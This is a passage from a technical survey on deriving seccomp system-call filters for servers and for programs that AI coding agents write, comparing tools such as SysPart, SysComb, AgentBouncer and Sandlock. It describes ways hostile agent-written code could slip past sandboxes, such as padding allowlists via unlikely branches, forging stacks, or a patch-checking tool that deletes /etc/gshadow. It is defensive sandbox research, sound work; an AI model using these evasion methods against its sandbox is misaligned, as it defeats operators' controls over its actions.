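### Two phases in a server

A single program may also need different system calls at different times. A web server reads its configuration, opens its network port and creates worker processes, then spends the rest of its run answering requests. Temporal specialization installs a stricter filter once start-up is over. Ordinary seccomp can enforce this because the new filter only removes calls from the allowlist.

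In Nginx, the serving phase begins at the function `ngx_worker_process_cycle`. Rajagopalan, Kleftogiorgos and colleagues explain in *SysPart* (2023) that Nginx needs `clone` to create its workers but not to serve requests. A filter for the program's whole life must therefore permit `clone`, but one installed when the serving phase begins can refuse it and so protect against a kernel flaw that attackers reach through that call.

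The best-known tool for this, TSP, needs the program's source code and a person to identify where the serving phase begins. That can be difficult in a program like the caching server memcached, which has several kinds of worker thread, each with its own starting point. If one thread lacks the stricter filter, an attacker who controls another may be able to trick the first into making a forbidden call. TSP also ignores plugins loaded at run time, such as Apache's encryption plugin, which can need 14 additional calls.

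SysPart works on compiled programs and finds the starting point mostly by itself:

1. It analyzes the program and its libraries to find every loop.
2. It runs the server under a simple workload and measures how long each thread spends in each outermost loop.
3. It takes the loop where a thread spends the most time as that thread's serving phase.
4. It finds all the code that the thread can reach from the start of this loop, including code that runs after the loop ends, and lists the system calls in it.
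5. It inserts the stricter filter just before the loop.

Rajagopalan and colleagues tested SysPart on six servers. It permitted 8.33% more calls than TSP on average, a small loss given that TSP uses source code. SysPart's filters stopped 54% to 79% of the attack programs tested and blocked 36% to 78% of the kernel flaws, depending on the server.

SysPart still has to account for child processes. If the server can start other programs while serving requests, SysPart tries to identify them through static analysis, a trace and a list from the user, then adds their system calls to the server's filter. Like sysfilter, it can trim the allowlist again when each program starts.

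The gain also seems small for interpreters. In the previous section's comparison, SysPart's lists were only slightly shorter than sysfilter's for the Python services and no shorter for the Node.js ones. An interpreter's main loop can run any built-in function, so few more system calls can be ruled out once start-up ends.

### Fifteen phases in Nginx

B-Side looks for phases without a trial run or any assumption about loops. It turns the program's control-flow graph into an automaton, a set of states in which each system call moves the program from one state to another. It then converts the automaton so that a given call can lead from a state to only one next state, which means the sequence of calls so far determines the current state. Finally, it merges groups of closely connected states into phases, and each phase permits only the calls that can come next.

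Thévenon and colleagues report that this took 20 minutes for Nginx, compared with four hours for a more direct search of the graph. B-Side found 15 phases:

| Phases | Code in each phase | Calls permitted, of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 small phases | 11 to 48 bytes | 1 |
| 11 large phases | About 840 to 864 kilobytes | 79 to 83 |

The small phases are very strict, but Nginx passes through them in a few instructions. It spends nearly all its time in the large phases, which permit only 11% to 15% fewer calls than a single list would. The large phases contain almost the same amount of code because a block of code can belong to several phases. Thévenon and colleagues think the many connections between states come from the overestimated control-flow graph and the conversion step. They saw similar results for the other applications.

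Even this modest gain depends on a filter that can be loosened again. Seccomp filters can only be tightened, so each phase must also permit every call that any later phase needs. The published transitions connect all 11 large phases in a loop, so each can run after any other and all would need the same list. At most four of the 93 calls are needed only by small phases, so the shared list would contain at least 89 and most of the saving would disappear. Keeping the saving would require modifying the kernel or using a separate monitoring process, and Thévenon and colleagues built neither.

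### SysComb's two strategies

SysComb can add system calls to a program's list or remove them as it runs, on a standard Linux kernel of version 6.6 or later. It uses eBPF, a newer relative of the BPF language used for seccomp filters, to run small programs inside the kernel. A developer specifies where in the code each new state begins. SysComb attaches a probe to each of these places, tracks every thread's state, and checks each system call against the list for that state.

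The lists normally come from test runs, during which SysComb records the calls made in each state and the transitions between states. It can also enforce lists from a static tool. A developer chooses between two strategies. In the seccomp-like strategy, each state permits its own calls and those of all the states that can follow it, so a thread never gains permission for a new call when it changes state. In the least-privilege strategy, each state permits only its own calls.

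Suppose the log counter has one state in which it opens app.log and another in which it counts the lines:

| State | Seccomp-like | Least-privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the file | openat, read, write, exit_group | openat |
| Counting the lines | read, write, exit_group | read, write, exit_group |

Both strategies remove openat from the allowlist before the program reads any data. An attacker who took over the program at that stage through a malicious log file could not make it open a private key, as they could with a single allowlist for the whole program.

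Under the least-privilege strategy, an attacker could gain permissions by jumping to a point where a more permissive state begins. SysComb therefore accepts only the transitions it recorded during test runs. The attacker can still follow a permitted transition and use the system calls allowed in the next state.

Rossi and colleagues tested SysComb on nine servers, including Nginx, Redis and MySQL, and divided each server's life into four states. This is how much shorter the lists were, on average, than a single list for the whole program:

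| State | Seccomp-like | Least-privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Starting up | 0% | 35% |
| Waiting for connections | 12% | 48% |
| Serving a request | 21% | 22% |
| Shutting down | 76% | 76% |

An attacker is most likely to take over a server while it handles a request, and in that state the two strategies differ by about one percentage point. Ordinary seccomp can therefore give a server most of the benefit of phases, if somebody can insert the filter at the right place.

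For 17 of 45 kernel flaws, the shorter serving-state lists protected more of the nine servers than the single lists did. The number of protected servers rose from one to three for flaws in setsockopt and stayed at six for flaws tied to execve and execveat. Of 17 calls that attack programs often use, the single lists blocked 56% on average and the serving-state lists blocked 73%. This is a larger benefit than B-Side's phases offer, but the comparison isn't fair because SysComb's lists came from traces and B-Side's from static analysis.

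Because the lists come from traces, a state's list may also lack calls the server needs. The test suites ran about 79% of the servers' code on average. All the servers passed their tests under SysComb's filters, but the same test suites had produced the lists, so they couldn't reveal a missing call that they never triggered.

SysComb can also place probes in other programs that an application starts. The least-privilege strategy might therefore give P1 and P2 separate lists without SysXCHG's kernel changes, but Rossi and colleagues report results only for the phases of servers. Loading SysComb requires administrator rights. For scripts, a developer would have to place the probes inside the interpreter and know which of its functions correspond to which of the script's actions.

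### Does an agent's work have phases?

Servers suit these methods because their order of events is known in advance and they run long enough to justify the analysis. In an agent's session, the language model chooses each step after receiving the result of the last one. The agent may edit a file, run the tests, install a missing package and run the tests again. These steps form a loop, like Nginx's large phases, so under seccomp a process that carries out all of them needs their combined allowlists for as long as it runs.

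A filter that could loosen again would avoid this, but the operator or a supervisor outside the agent's control would have to decide when to loosen it. If an installation command were enough to restore the network calls, the agent could restore them at any time by running one.

The operator can, however, impose an order. For example, the sandbox could install the project's dependencies before the agent starts, then begin the session under a filter that blocks the calls only installation needs. This transition happens once and in one direction, so seccomp can enforce it. But the agent then can't install another package later without help from outside the filter.

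The sandbox can also start each command from a launcher that isn't under a strict filter, instead of from one long-lived shell. The commands then don't inherit one another's filters, so `cat` can have a short allowlist even if the next command is a package manager. A command like `make test` would still need a combined allowlist for everything it starts.

Phases are less useful inside a program the agent wrote, because the program itself may be hostile. A hostile log counter could open the private key during its file-opening state and keep the contents in memory. It could also delay the transition to a stricter state indefinitely.

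The boundary between trusted start-up code and the agent's own code doesn't have this weakness. It exists in every run, whatever the agent writes. The loader or interpreter does its work first, and the filter takes effect before the agent's first line runs. Saphire does this for PHP scripts. Compiled programs need more care because they can include functions that run before main, such as f9 in the eleven-function example. A filter installed at main would be too late to restrict those functions.

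## Deriving a filter for code an agent has just written

An agent can write and run a new program every few minutes, so a sandbox that derives a filter for each one has to work without a person's help. For a compiled program, the procedure would have seven steps:

1. Receive the source code and copy it to a place that the agent can't change.
2. Build it with a compiler and options that the sandbox chooses.
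3. Analyse the program and its libraries to get the derived list, A.
4. Compare A with a ceiling, C, which lists the calls that the sandbox's operator is willing to permit.
5. Install the resulting filter while the program loads, before the agent's code runs.
6. Run the program.
7. Decide what to do if the filter refuses a call.

Running the compiler in the sandbox helps the analysis, because sysfilter needs position-independent code and prunes more when it has symbols, and the compiler can produce both. But a makefile or build script can contain any command, so the build needs sandboxing as well as the program. If a launcher installs the filter and then executes the program, the filter has to permit execve. Installing the filter during loading avoids this.

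No published system appears to do all of this for agents. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) comes closest, but it doesn't analyse code in advance. It uses a seccomp filter to pass calls that involve files, programs, networks or processes to a supervising process. The supervisor applies 60 general rules. For requests that neither the rules nor its earlier decisions cover, it uses a language model to assess whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. In tests with 340 attacks on a coding agent, the system reduced the attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%.

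Joos and Pradel also tested the rules without the language model, refusing everything the rules didn't cover. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.24% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 72.94% for the full system, mainly because the rules didn't let it write to the repository. A list derived separately for each program would avoid many of these failures, because it permits every call the program makes. Its main weakness is that it also permits every call a hostile program makes.

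### Why a sound list doesn't stop hostile code

sysfilter and Chestnut protect trusted programs from attackers who hijack them. DeMarinis and colleagues assume that such an attacker can exploit memory errors repeatedly, read and change the program's memory, and eventually run any code inside the process. Canella and colleagues suggest using Chestnut for browsers and PDF readers, which often handle hostile content, but there too the program is trustworthy and only its input is not.

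In these cases the attacker often wants calls that the developer never used, and the filter blocks them. This protection disappears if the author of the code is hostile. Let H be the calls that the code uses to do harm. The code makes these calls itself, so H ⊆ R. For a sound list, R ⊆ A, so H ⊆ A, and the filter never stops the code from doing what its author wrote it to do.

In one attack that Joos and Pradel tested, a tool called validate_patch checks a software patch, as described, and then deletes /etc/gshadow, a system file that holds group passwords. A sound list for this tool must permit the call that deletes files. AgentBouncer stopped the attack because its supervisor could use the file's name and the agent's task, which a system call list doesn't include.

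The same argument applies to mistakes. If an agent misunderstands its instructions and writes a program that deletes the wrong directory, the derived list will permit the deletion.

A derived list can still stop code that the analysis never covered. Suppose an attacker uses a malicious log file to hijack the log counter from earlier sections, whose list has eight calls besides those needed at start-up. The attacker can't accept incoming connections, because the list lacks listen, and can't delete files, because it lacks unlink and unlinkat. A general filter like ai-jail's would permit these calls. The attacker could still empty a file by opening it with openat and the O_TRUNC flag.

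The list also limits code that the program later downloads and runs, since that code inherits the filter. But a hostile author who knows which calls the downloaded code will need can add them to the first program, in a branch that runs only on some unlikely input. The analysis can't rule the branch out, so it puts the calls on the list, and the downloaded code can then make them.

A hostile author gains more by padding the allowlist than by hiding calls from the analysis, because the filter blocks any call that isn't on the list.

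### Capping the list with a ceiling

An operator can limit padding by enforcing only the calls that are on both lists, A ∩ C. *ClawLess* (2026) similarly requires that a sandbox have no more permissions for a file or other resource than the agent using the sandbox. It uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all hold at once, to look for policies that break its rules. Checking lists of system calls is much simpler, because the sandbox only has to compare two sets of numbers.

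With a ceiling, the filter blocks the harmful calls in H \ C. The ceiling alone would block the same calls, because every call in H is already in A. So all the protection against a hostile author who can pad the list comes from the ceiling. The derived list helps against hijacking and unplanned downloads, where it blocks calls that the ceiling permits but the analysed program never makes.

The ceiling therefore deserves more care than the analysis. If it must cover compilers, package managers and test servers, it will be much like the general filters that agent sandboxes already use. A ceiling can be much shorter if the operator sets a separate one for each kind of program, such as those that only read and summarise local files.

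### Using the list as a declaration

The sandbox could also have a person or an automatic policy review the derived list before the program runs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for skills, which are add-ons that extend an agent's abilities. Each skill would declare the permissions it needs, the user would approve them, and the agent's runtime would enforce them. Unlike a declaration written by the author, a derived list can't omit a system call the program could make if the analysis is sound.

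People may not review such lists well. Pirch and colleagues warn that users get tired of approval requests and tend to grant too much. In *Playing in the Sandbox*, one developer asked ChatGPT for a seccomp policy and trusted the result, although it needlessly let the application start other programs. A list of 90 call names would be hard for most users to judge. A short summary, such as "can use the network" or "can start other programs", would be easier to judge but would hide differences between the calls in each group.

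False positives also matter more when the list decides whether a program may run. Suppose an agent writes 200 programs that process local files, and the operator forbids execve because such programs shouldn't start others. Ten of them do try to start another program. The analysis lists execve for all ten, but also wrongly lists it for 60 of the other 190.

| How the sandbox uses the derived list | Programs that run | Programs that can use execve | Programs wrongly rejected |
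|---|---|---|---|
| Enforces it without a ceiling | 200 | 70 | 0 |
| Enforces only calls also on the ceiling | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects any program whose list exceeds the ceiling | 130 | 0 | 60 |

Without a ceiling, each false positive is an excess permission. Intersecting the analysis's list with a ceiling that excludes execve makes a false positive for execve harmless, because the filter refuses a call that the program never makes. A false positive for a call on the ceiling is still an excess permission. If the ceiling permits chmod and the analysis wrongly lists it for 40 programs, those 40 can change file permissions without needing to.

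When the sandbox rejects programs instead, only one rejection in seven is correct. Reviewing the 70 rejected programs at three minutes each would take a person three and a half hours, three of them spent on false alarms. False alarms become more common as more calls are forbidden. If the analysis wrongly listed each of ten forbidden calls for 5% of programs, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 40% of harmless programs (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

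Rejection does have the advantage that a rejected program never starts. Under the intersection, the ten offending programs run until they try execve, and by then they may have changed files or sent data.

The Debian survey by DeMarinis and colleagues suggests which calls would be useful as warnings. Rejecting every program with mount on its sysfilter list would exclude more than a third of Debian's programs, though probably few of those ever mount a file system. Fewer than 1% have ptrace or bpf on their lists, so finding either call on the list for a newly written data-processing program is unusual enough to justify a closer look. For most other calls, enforcing the intersection takes less effort than reviewing the list.

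### Deriving the list from the task

An attractive alternative is to derive the allowlist from the task description, because a hostile program can add calls to a list derived from its code but can't change what the user asked for. This approach also targets T, the calls the task needs, instead of R, the calls the program can make.

Several researchers have proposed deriving an agent's permissions from the description of its task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that an agent's privileges change with each task and that the system has to predict them. If the user asks a browser agent to comment on a particular issue in a software project, the policy should let it open that issue and write in the comment box. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) includes a prompt for a language model to decide from the user's request which tools to allow and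 with what restrictions.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measures how often such predictions are right. The study uses 600 invented office tasks, each labelled with the permissions it needs from a set of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The system grants a permission only if the user's department is allowed to have it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no company rule forbids the combination.

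These are the results for two classifiers on the 100 tasks that Noyan set aside for testing:

| Classifier | Tasks given an unneeded permission | Tasks denied a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained for this job | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples | 42% | 11% |

Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should deny a needed permission on fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met this standard at any of the six settings tested. Weighted by risk, the department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the permissions that agents would otherwise hold, and adding the smaller classifier still raised this to 84.4%. Both figures include needed permissions that the system wrongly removed.

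These systems predict tools and credentials, and predicting system calls would be harder. The task "Count the lines in app.log" doesn't specify whether the program will use open or openat, or which calls its language runtime will make to manage memory. Joos and Pradel add that a policy derived from the task has to cover every resource the agent will need, although a coding agent often learns what it needs only as it works.

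The task description could determine which actions are permitted, and the analysis could find the calls that the program uses for them. The log counter's task is to read one file and print a number, which doesn't require the network, other programs or changes to file permissions. A ceiling based on this task would therefore exclude socket, connect, execve and chmod. Intersecting it with the derived list would leave openat, read, write and exit_group, the four calls in T. None of these studies tested this combination, and a wrong prediction of what the task needs would break the program.

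The description also has to come from a trustworthy source. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too many permissions if an attacker manipulates the description. An attacker could do this if the description includes text from a web page or a bug report, or if the agent writes the description of each step itself.

### When the filter refuses a call

sysfilter's filters kill the process when it makes a forbidden call. That makes sense for a server that an attacker may have taken over, but newly written code often triggers refusals for innocent reasons. Returning an error gives the program a chance to continue.

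AgentBouncer makes refused requests fail with an ordinary permission error. In the runs without attacks, Joos and Pradel found that 3.42% of the agent's tool calls had at least one request mistakenly refused, but only 0.25% failed as a result. For example, ls tries to read /etc/passwd to turn user numbers into names, but prints the numbers if it can't. These refusals usually concerned a single file or address, so a filter that refuses a system call for every file would probably cause more failures.

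The supervisor also adds a note to the tool's output about refused requests, so the agent can tell why something failed. A sandbox with derived filters could do the same. The agent might then rewrite the program to use a different call for the same purpose, so the ceiling should exclude every call that can serve a forbidden purpose.

The right response to a refused call depends on which list lacks it. If the ceiling excludes the call, the operator's policy has worked and the program shouldn't get it. If the ceiling permits the call but the derived list doesn't, either the analysis missed a legitimate call or something has hijacked the program, and the call number alone isn't enough to tell which.

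Rerunning the program under the ceiling alone would allow a call that the analysis missed, but it would also remove the derived list when an attack might have caused the refusal. A more cautious sandbox would add only the refused call to the list and restart from a clean copy of the files, in case the interrupted run had changed them. The restart would need a new process, because seccomp can't loosen a filter already in place.

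### Analysis time and memory

According to *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), agents may run dozens of short commands a minute. At 30 commands a minute, each has an average of two seconds. The table shows how long B-Side and Chestnut each took to analyze the same four programs. The last column shows the time that Chestnut's compiler version added to the build.

| Program | B-Side | B-Side's peak memory | Chestnut, binary | Chestnut, compiler |
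|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | 25 min | 11.9 GB | 41 s | 2.4 s |
| memcached | 21 min | 9.8 GB | 8 s | 0.35 s |
| Nginx | 8 min | 2.5 GB | 277 s | 7.9 s |
| SQLite | 7 min | 3.1 GB | 45 s | 0.8 s |

The researchers used different machines, but the differences are too large for hardware to explain. Thévenon and colleagues didn't try to make B-Side fast, because they expected users to analyse each program once. An agent may change and rebuild a program after every failed test, so it would have to repeat the analysis each time. Running four analyses as large as the one for Redis at once would also take almost 48 GB of memory.

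sysfilter had a median of about 30 seconds per program, and finished 90% of programs within 200 seconds. Chestnut's binary version took between 2 and 10 seconds for small busybox utilities, which are probably closer in size to what an agent writes in one step, but almost 11 minutes for FFmpeg.

The compiler version is the most promising for speed. The sandbox has the agent's source code and has to compile it anyway, and the analysis added less than half a second for each of the ten small utilities that Canella and colleagues tested. But this version works only for C programs and needs a modified compiler. Scripts need the separate methods described earlier.

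Installing the filter takes little time by comparison. Canella and colleagues measured 0.58 milliseconds for `true`, whose list has 3 calls, and 9.92 milliseconds for Nginx, whose list has 105.

### Reusing earlier results

Most of an agent's commands run programs that were already on the machine, such as git, grep or a compiler. The sandbox can analyse these in advance and look up their allowlists when they run. Suppose an agent runs 30 commands in a minute, and three of them are newly built programs. Chestnut's binary version would need about 10 seconds to analyse those three at 3.4 seconds each, its average for busybox utilities, and sysfilter would need 90 seconds at its median speed. B-Side would need 21 minutes if each program took as long as SQLite, although a small program should be faster.

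Chestnut's times for individual programs already depend on reusing saved results for the C library. sysfilter analyses a program and its libraries as one graph, so a sandbox could save the allowlist for each program but would have to repeat the whole analysis whenever the agent changed the program.

The sandbox can reuse more of its saved results if it links programs dynamically, because each library then stays in its own file. Static linking copies library code into every program, so even a "hello world" program that Thévenon and colleagues tested had about 32,000 basic blocks, compared with 83,000 for Nginx.

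A saved list is safe to reuse only if the program and its libraries haven't changed since the analysis. An agent could install a new version of a library, or submit one program for analysis and then replace the file with another. Joos and Pradel describe a similar risk in AgentBouncer, where an attacker could overwrite a script after the supervisor has approved it. The sandbox can guard against this by storing each list with cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of file contents) of the program and every library it loads. It should also keep the lists where the agent can't write, and prevent changes to the files between checking the hashes and starting the program.

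If there is no saved list, the sandbox could run the program under the ceiling while the analysis finishes, then use the derived list from the next run on. This would help with a test program that the agent runs many times, but not with a program that runs only once.

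## Narrowing the list with evidence from running code

Static analysis can't determine which of the calls it lists a program will actually make. For example, sysverify's lists permitted about six times as many calls as Zhan and colleagues saw the programs make. Evidence from real runs can narrow this gap. A tool can use it to shorten the list, or leave the list unchanged and check some calls as the program makes them.

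### Recording what the program does

Chestnut has an optional second phase, Finalyzer, which runs the program under a filter that reports its system calls to a parent process. When a call first occurs, the parent logs it and allows it from then on. Finalyzer then compares the log with the static list, adds any calls that the static analysis missed and, if the developer wants, removes any calls that never occurred.

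Let A be the static list and D the recorded calls. Adding gives A ∪ D, which can repair a filter but never shortens it. Removing the unobserved calls as well leaves

(A ∪ D) \ (A \ D) = D

A developer who uses both steps therefore ends up with the recorded calls alone, and the static analysis no longer affects the list.

An ordinary run of the log counter from earlier sections makes four calls besides those needed at start-up: openat, read, write and exit_group. Removing the calls not seen in that run would cut the program's eight-call list to these four. This would remove execve and chmod, which were listed by mistake, but also socket and connect, so the program would fail the first time somebody used the download option.

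For FFmpeg, removing the calls that never appeared in the trace would cut the compiler version's list from 63 calls to about 27. But the tests skipped more than a third of FFmpeg's functions, so the trace can't show whether those functions need more calls. Canella and colleagues report how many calls Finalyzer added, but not whether programs kept working after it removed any.

Recording is also slow. A very simple system call took 17,103 processor cycles under Finalyzer and 1,358 without it. Canella and colleagues accept this because a developer would record the calls before release, in a controlled environment and with a program that isn't malicious. An agent's program usually has no such stage. As *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out, there is no developer to set an agent's access policy, only a user who may know little about security.

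The calls also take effect during the recording. If a program deletes the wrong directory while Finalyzer is recording, the directory is lost and the deletion call is added to the list. For hostile code, a recorded list has one advantage over a sound static list. If a program does nothing harmful until after the recording, the filter still blocks any call it did not make during the recording.

Better inputs can reduce the number of missed calls. A fuzzer generates large numbers of inputs and looks for crashes. In *Seccomp Filters from Fuzzing*, Gelderie, Barth and colleagues (2022) used a fuzzer to find calls missing from the filter's list. The filter kills the program when it makes a call not yet on the list, and the fuzzer registers a crash. The tool then adds the call and continues until a set time passes without a new one.

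With a three-minute limit, the tool found all 33 calls that the researchers had identified by hand for ls. For diff, it missed stat and lstat. The tool varies only the command-line options and the standard input, so it can miss calls that depend on a configuration file or a reply from the network.

### Tests written by language models

A language model can write far more tests than most developers would. Ahn, Kim and colleagues, in *Hybrid Seccomp Profiling with LLM Assistance for Container Security*, a poster at the NDSS 2026 security conference, use one to trace five server programs:

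1. They collect the program's documentation and questions about it from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other.
2. The model writes scenarios for using the program, varies them and turns them into test code.
3. The tests run in a controlled environment while the system records the calls.
4. The system merges the recorded calls with the list from an existing static tool.

The table compares the recorded calls with Confine's list. The last column shows the size of the merged list if Confine supplies the static part.

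| Program | Tests | Calls recorded | Confine's list | Recorded calls that Confine missed | Merged list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | 14,545 | 70 | 148 | 2 | 150 |
| Nginx | 20,350 | 76 | 170 | 1 | 171 |
| memcached | 5,179 | 48 | 150 | 2 | 152 |
| Apache | 30,724 | 65 | 151 | 2 | 153 |
| PostgreSQL | 114,718 | 93 | 249 | 2 | 251 |

Chestnut's compiler version missed more calls, between 6 and 15 per program. Part of that gap arose because the traced containers used glibc while Chestnut's lists were for musl. In containers that used musl, the compiler version missed between 3 and 12.

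Merging fixes omissions but makes the list longer. Ahn and colleagues chose this because they consider a slightly looser filter better than one that crashes the application. To deal with the surplus, they plan to count how often a program makes the calls that only the static tool found, and to raise an alert when the count passes a threshold. For Redis, they would monitor 80 of the 150 calls this way. They haven't built the alert system yet.

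An alert may come too late. Joos and Pradel tested the monitoring tool AgentSentinel against the malicious patch checker described in the previous section. AgentSentinel correctly flagged the deletion of the password file and killed the process, but the file was already gone. With any threshold above one, an attacker could also use execve once without setting off an alert.

Even thousands of tests can miss system calls that a program makes. For the musl versions, Ahn and colleagues compare their traces with reference lists, for which they resolved the library's pointer calls by hand. The tests triggered 56 calls for Apache, matching the number in its reference list, but only 44 for memcached, whose reference list has 81. Some of the difference may be calls that memcached never makes, since the reference list also comes from a call graph. However, memcached's own test suite triggered 59 calls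 in Chestnut's evaluation, more than the 48 that the generated tests triggered with glibc.

*AI-assisted sandboxing container policy generation* (Vo and Liljestrand, 2026) describes a similar system from a Huawei laboratory in Helsinki. The model gets up to three attempts to repair each failing test. The resulting filters permitted 155 system calls for PostgreSQL, 138 for the search engine Elasticsearch and 63 for memcached. Together with limits on administrator privileges, they blocked 68 of 70 attack attempts.

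Vo and Liljestrand's list for PostgreSQL has 155 calls, compared with 93 for Ahn and colleagues, who ran about 260 times as many tests. Vo and Liljestrand's memcached list is also longer, although they ran less than a tenth as many tests as Ahn and colleagues. The number of tests is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a trace is, unless the two groups counted different calls, for example if only one included those a container makes while starting.

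To check that a filter doesn't break the container, Vo and Liljestrand rerun 20% of the tests with the filter applied. If those tests also contributed to the trace, they are unlikely to reveal a missing call.

This work makes sense for a database that thousands of people will run for years, but for a ten-line script it would take far more effort than writing the script.

### Checking how the program reached a call

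sysverify keeps the whole static list but checks suspicious calls when they happen. It is older than its posting date of October 2025 suggests, since Ahn and colleagues cite it from a 2022 journal volume.

The check relies on the stack, an area of memory where a program stores the address to return to after each function call. These addresses show the chain of functions that led to a system call. If an attacker hijacks the log counter and jumps straight to the library code that calls execve, the stack probably won't contain the return addresses that a normal call leaves.

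Zhan and colleagues tried two rules for choosing which calls to check. One selects the calls that the static analysis could reach only with the help of a function pointer, and the other selects every call that didn't occur in 100 recorded runs. The check then works like this:

1. A modified loader reports where each library sits in memory to a kernel module.
2. The module puts its own check in front of the kernel's handler for each suspicious call.
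3. When a process makes one of these calls, the module confirms that the process belongs to the protected program.
4. It confirms that the stack is in its proper place and that the call comes from an expected instruction.
5. It reads the stack from the top, matches the return addresses to library functions, and stops when it reaches the program's own code.
6. If the chain matches a path from the static analysis, the module permits the call and stops checking it for that program. Otherwise it refuses the call.

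All 100 test programs kept working. Seccomp filters from the static lists blocked 87 known kernel flaws in at least some programs, and 50 of those in every program. Checking the pointer-related calls protected programs against up to 8 more. With the rule for rare calls, Zhan and colleagues count an average of 71 mitigated flaws per program, 81% more than with Confine. These counts assume that an attacker can't get a call past the check.

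The programs ran about 1% slower on average. In a separate test, 1,000 file opens took 0.28 milliseconds instead of 0.27. Zhan and colleagues describe this increase as less than 1%, although the rounded figures imply nearly 4%. The slowdown is small partly because the module checks each system call only the first time a program uses it. An attacker who takes over a program after it has legitimately used execve can therefore use execve without a check.

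An attacker who controls the stack could also fill it with the return addresses of a legitimate path. Zhan and colleagues expect this to be difficult. Many programs place secret values on the stack that reveal an overwrite, and an operator can compile the libraries in a way that hides each function's location from attackers. A forged stack may also crash the program when the system call returns.

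These defences suit a server under attack from outside. Code that an agent wrote already runs inside the process and can usually read the libraries in its own memory, so their layout wouldn't stay secret. A hostile program also doesn't need to forge anything, because it can call the library's execve function normally and the stack will show a legitimate path.

### A supervisor for selected calls

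Sandlock, which Wang and Zheng designed in 2026 for code that agents run on developers' machines, doesn't derive a list from the program. They argue that an agent's behaviour is "generated, not known in advance", whereas a static policy has to be ready before the agent decides what to do. In their example, `npm install` needs the network to download JavaScript packages and has to write to the project's package directory, but the tests the agent runs next should have neither permission. The right decision can also depend on a value that nobody could have listed beforehand, such as the address a program is about to contact.

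This is a strong argument against using one policy for a whole session. It is weaker against a filter derived separately for each program, because the agent has already written the code and a tool can analyse it. But even that filter can't account for data that arrives while the program runs.

Sandlock enforces each rule at the earliest point where it can make a reliable decision. Landlock handles fixed rules about files, TCP ports and communication between processes. A seccomp filter refuses some calls outright. The filter sends a third group to a supervisor, a separate process that can permit a call, refuse it or carry it out for the program:

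| Calls | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|
| connect, bind and the calls that send data | Checks the destination, and web requests if the operator has set rules for them |
| execve and execveat | Lets the operator's own code inspect the command and tighten the rules |
| openat, unlinkat, mkdirat, renameat2 and getdents64 | Keeps changes to files separate from the originals |
| clone, clone3, fork and vfork | Limits the number of processes |
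| mmap, munmap and brk | Limits memory |

By default, the calls that the filter refuses outright are mainly those that Landlock has no rules for. Wang and Zheng give this principle but don't name the calls. Every call that is neither refused outright nor in the table goes straight to the kernel. In that respect, Sandlock resembles the blocklists of Codex and ai-jail, and a program may still have access to many system calls that it doesn't need.

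The supervisor can read the program's memory, which a seccomp filter can't do. When a program tries to connect to a server, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, using a duplicate of the program's socket. The program can't swap in another address after the check because the kernel never reads the program's version. With execve, the kernel has to read the program's memory, so Sandlock first freezes every thread and process that could change it. If it can't freeze them, it refuses the call.

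For example, an operator can use this to cut off the network when the test runner starts. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on the command's name to stop hostile code, which can rename a program or reimplement it.

Sandlock can also hold back a program's file changes until the operator has seen them, and then apply or discard them. For code that runs once, this may be more useful than a list of allowed calls, because the operator can see which files the program changed. Sandlock doesn't hold back network requests, so data that a program has sent can't be retrieved.

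Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Docker took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock to run a trivial command. Redis handled as many requests under Sandlock as without it, within the variation between runs. Supervising network traffic raised the round trip for a small message from 20 to 55 microseconds, but that delay hardly matters compared with the time a language model call takes. AgentBouncer, whose supervisor consults a language model, added an average of 47 seconds and $0.0036 per coding task.

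Wang and Zheng say Sandlock isn't designed to protect against kernel flaws, side channels (leaks through timing, for example) or deliberate exhaustion of kernel resources. They recommend a microVM for running hostile code from many customers on one machine. A derived allowlist could cover part of what Sandlock leaves open by blocking a program's access to kernel code it doesn't need. Sandlock also requires Linux 6.12 or later, and it can inspect encrypted web traffic only if the program trusts a certificate the sandbox supplies.

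### Asking a model for the filter

The easiest method is to ask a language model which calls to permit. One of the seven developers in *Playing in the Sandbox* did this for the watchdog script by recording its calls with strace, pasting the output into ChatGPT and asking for a filter.

The first version permitted everything by default, which the developer noticed and corrected. The next one broke the script after a few rounds because it didn't allow rename. The script renames its log file once the file reaches a certain size, and the recording had stopped before that happened. The developer found the cause after a hint from the researchers. The final filter allowed 26 calls, including the unneeded one for starting other programs. This developer took the longest of the participants whose filters worked.

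Another participant, who wrote a filter by hand from strace output rather than with ChatGPT, also permitted calls that the script needed only while starting, including the one that begins every strace record. Both participants treated everything in the trace as necessary, and neither compared it with the source code closely enough to remove the start-up calls.

In a more recent anecdote, from *AI solving problems* (2026), a programmer describes a coding agent working on a program whose filter killed it when glibc tried to read a system setting. The agent proposed making read-only uses of openat return an error instead. The program would keep running but still couldn't open the file, and the filter would still kill it if it tried to open any file for writing. The programmer approved the change.

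One success and one failure, more than a year apart and on different tasks, are weak evidence of how reliable such filters are. No study appears to have measured how often current models write a filter that is both complete and tight. Static analysis could help check the model's filter. If the list derived for a program contains calls that the model left out, the sandbox could prompt the model to justify each omission from the source code before the program runs. The model that writes the filter should be separate from the agent that wrote the program, since a manipulated agent could request any call.

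### Code that runs once

The table compares the five approaches when the program is new and may never run again.

| Approach | Could it block a call the program needs? | What excess remains? | Suitable for one run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording calls and removing the rest | Yes, any call that the recorded runs didn't trigger | Calls from earlier runs that this task doesn't need | No, it needs earlier runs |
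| Generated tests merged with a static list | Only if both methods missed it | The whole static surplus, with alerts planned | No, it needs hundreds or thousands of tests |
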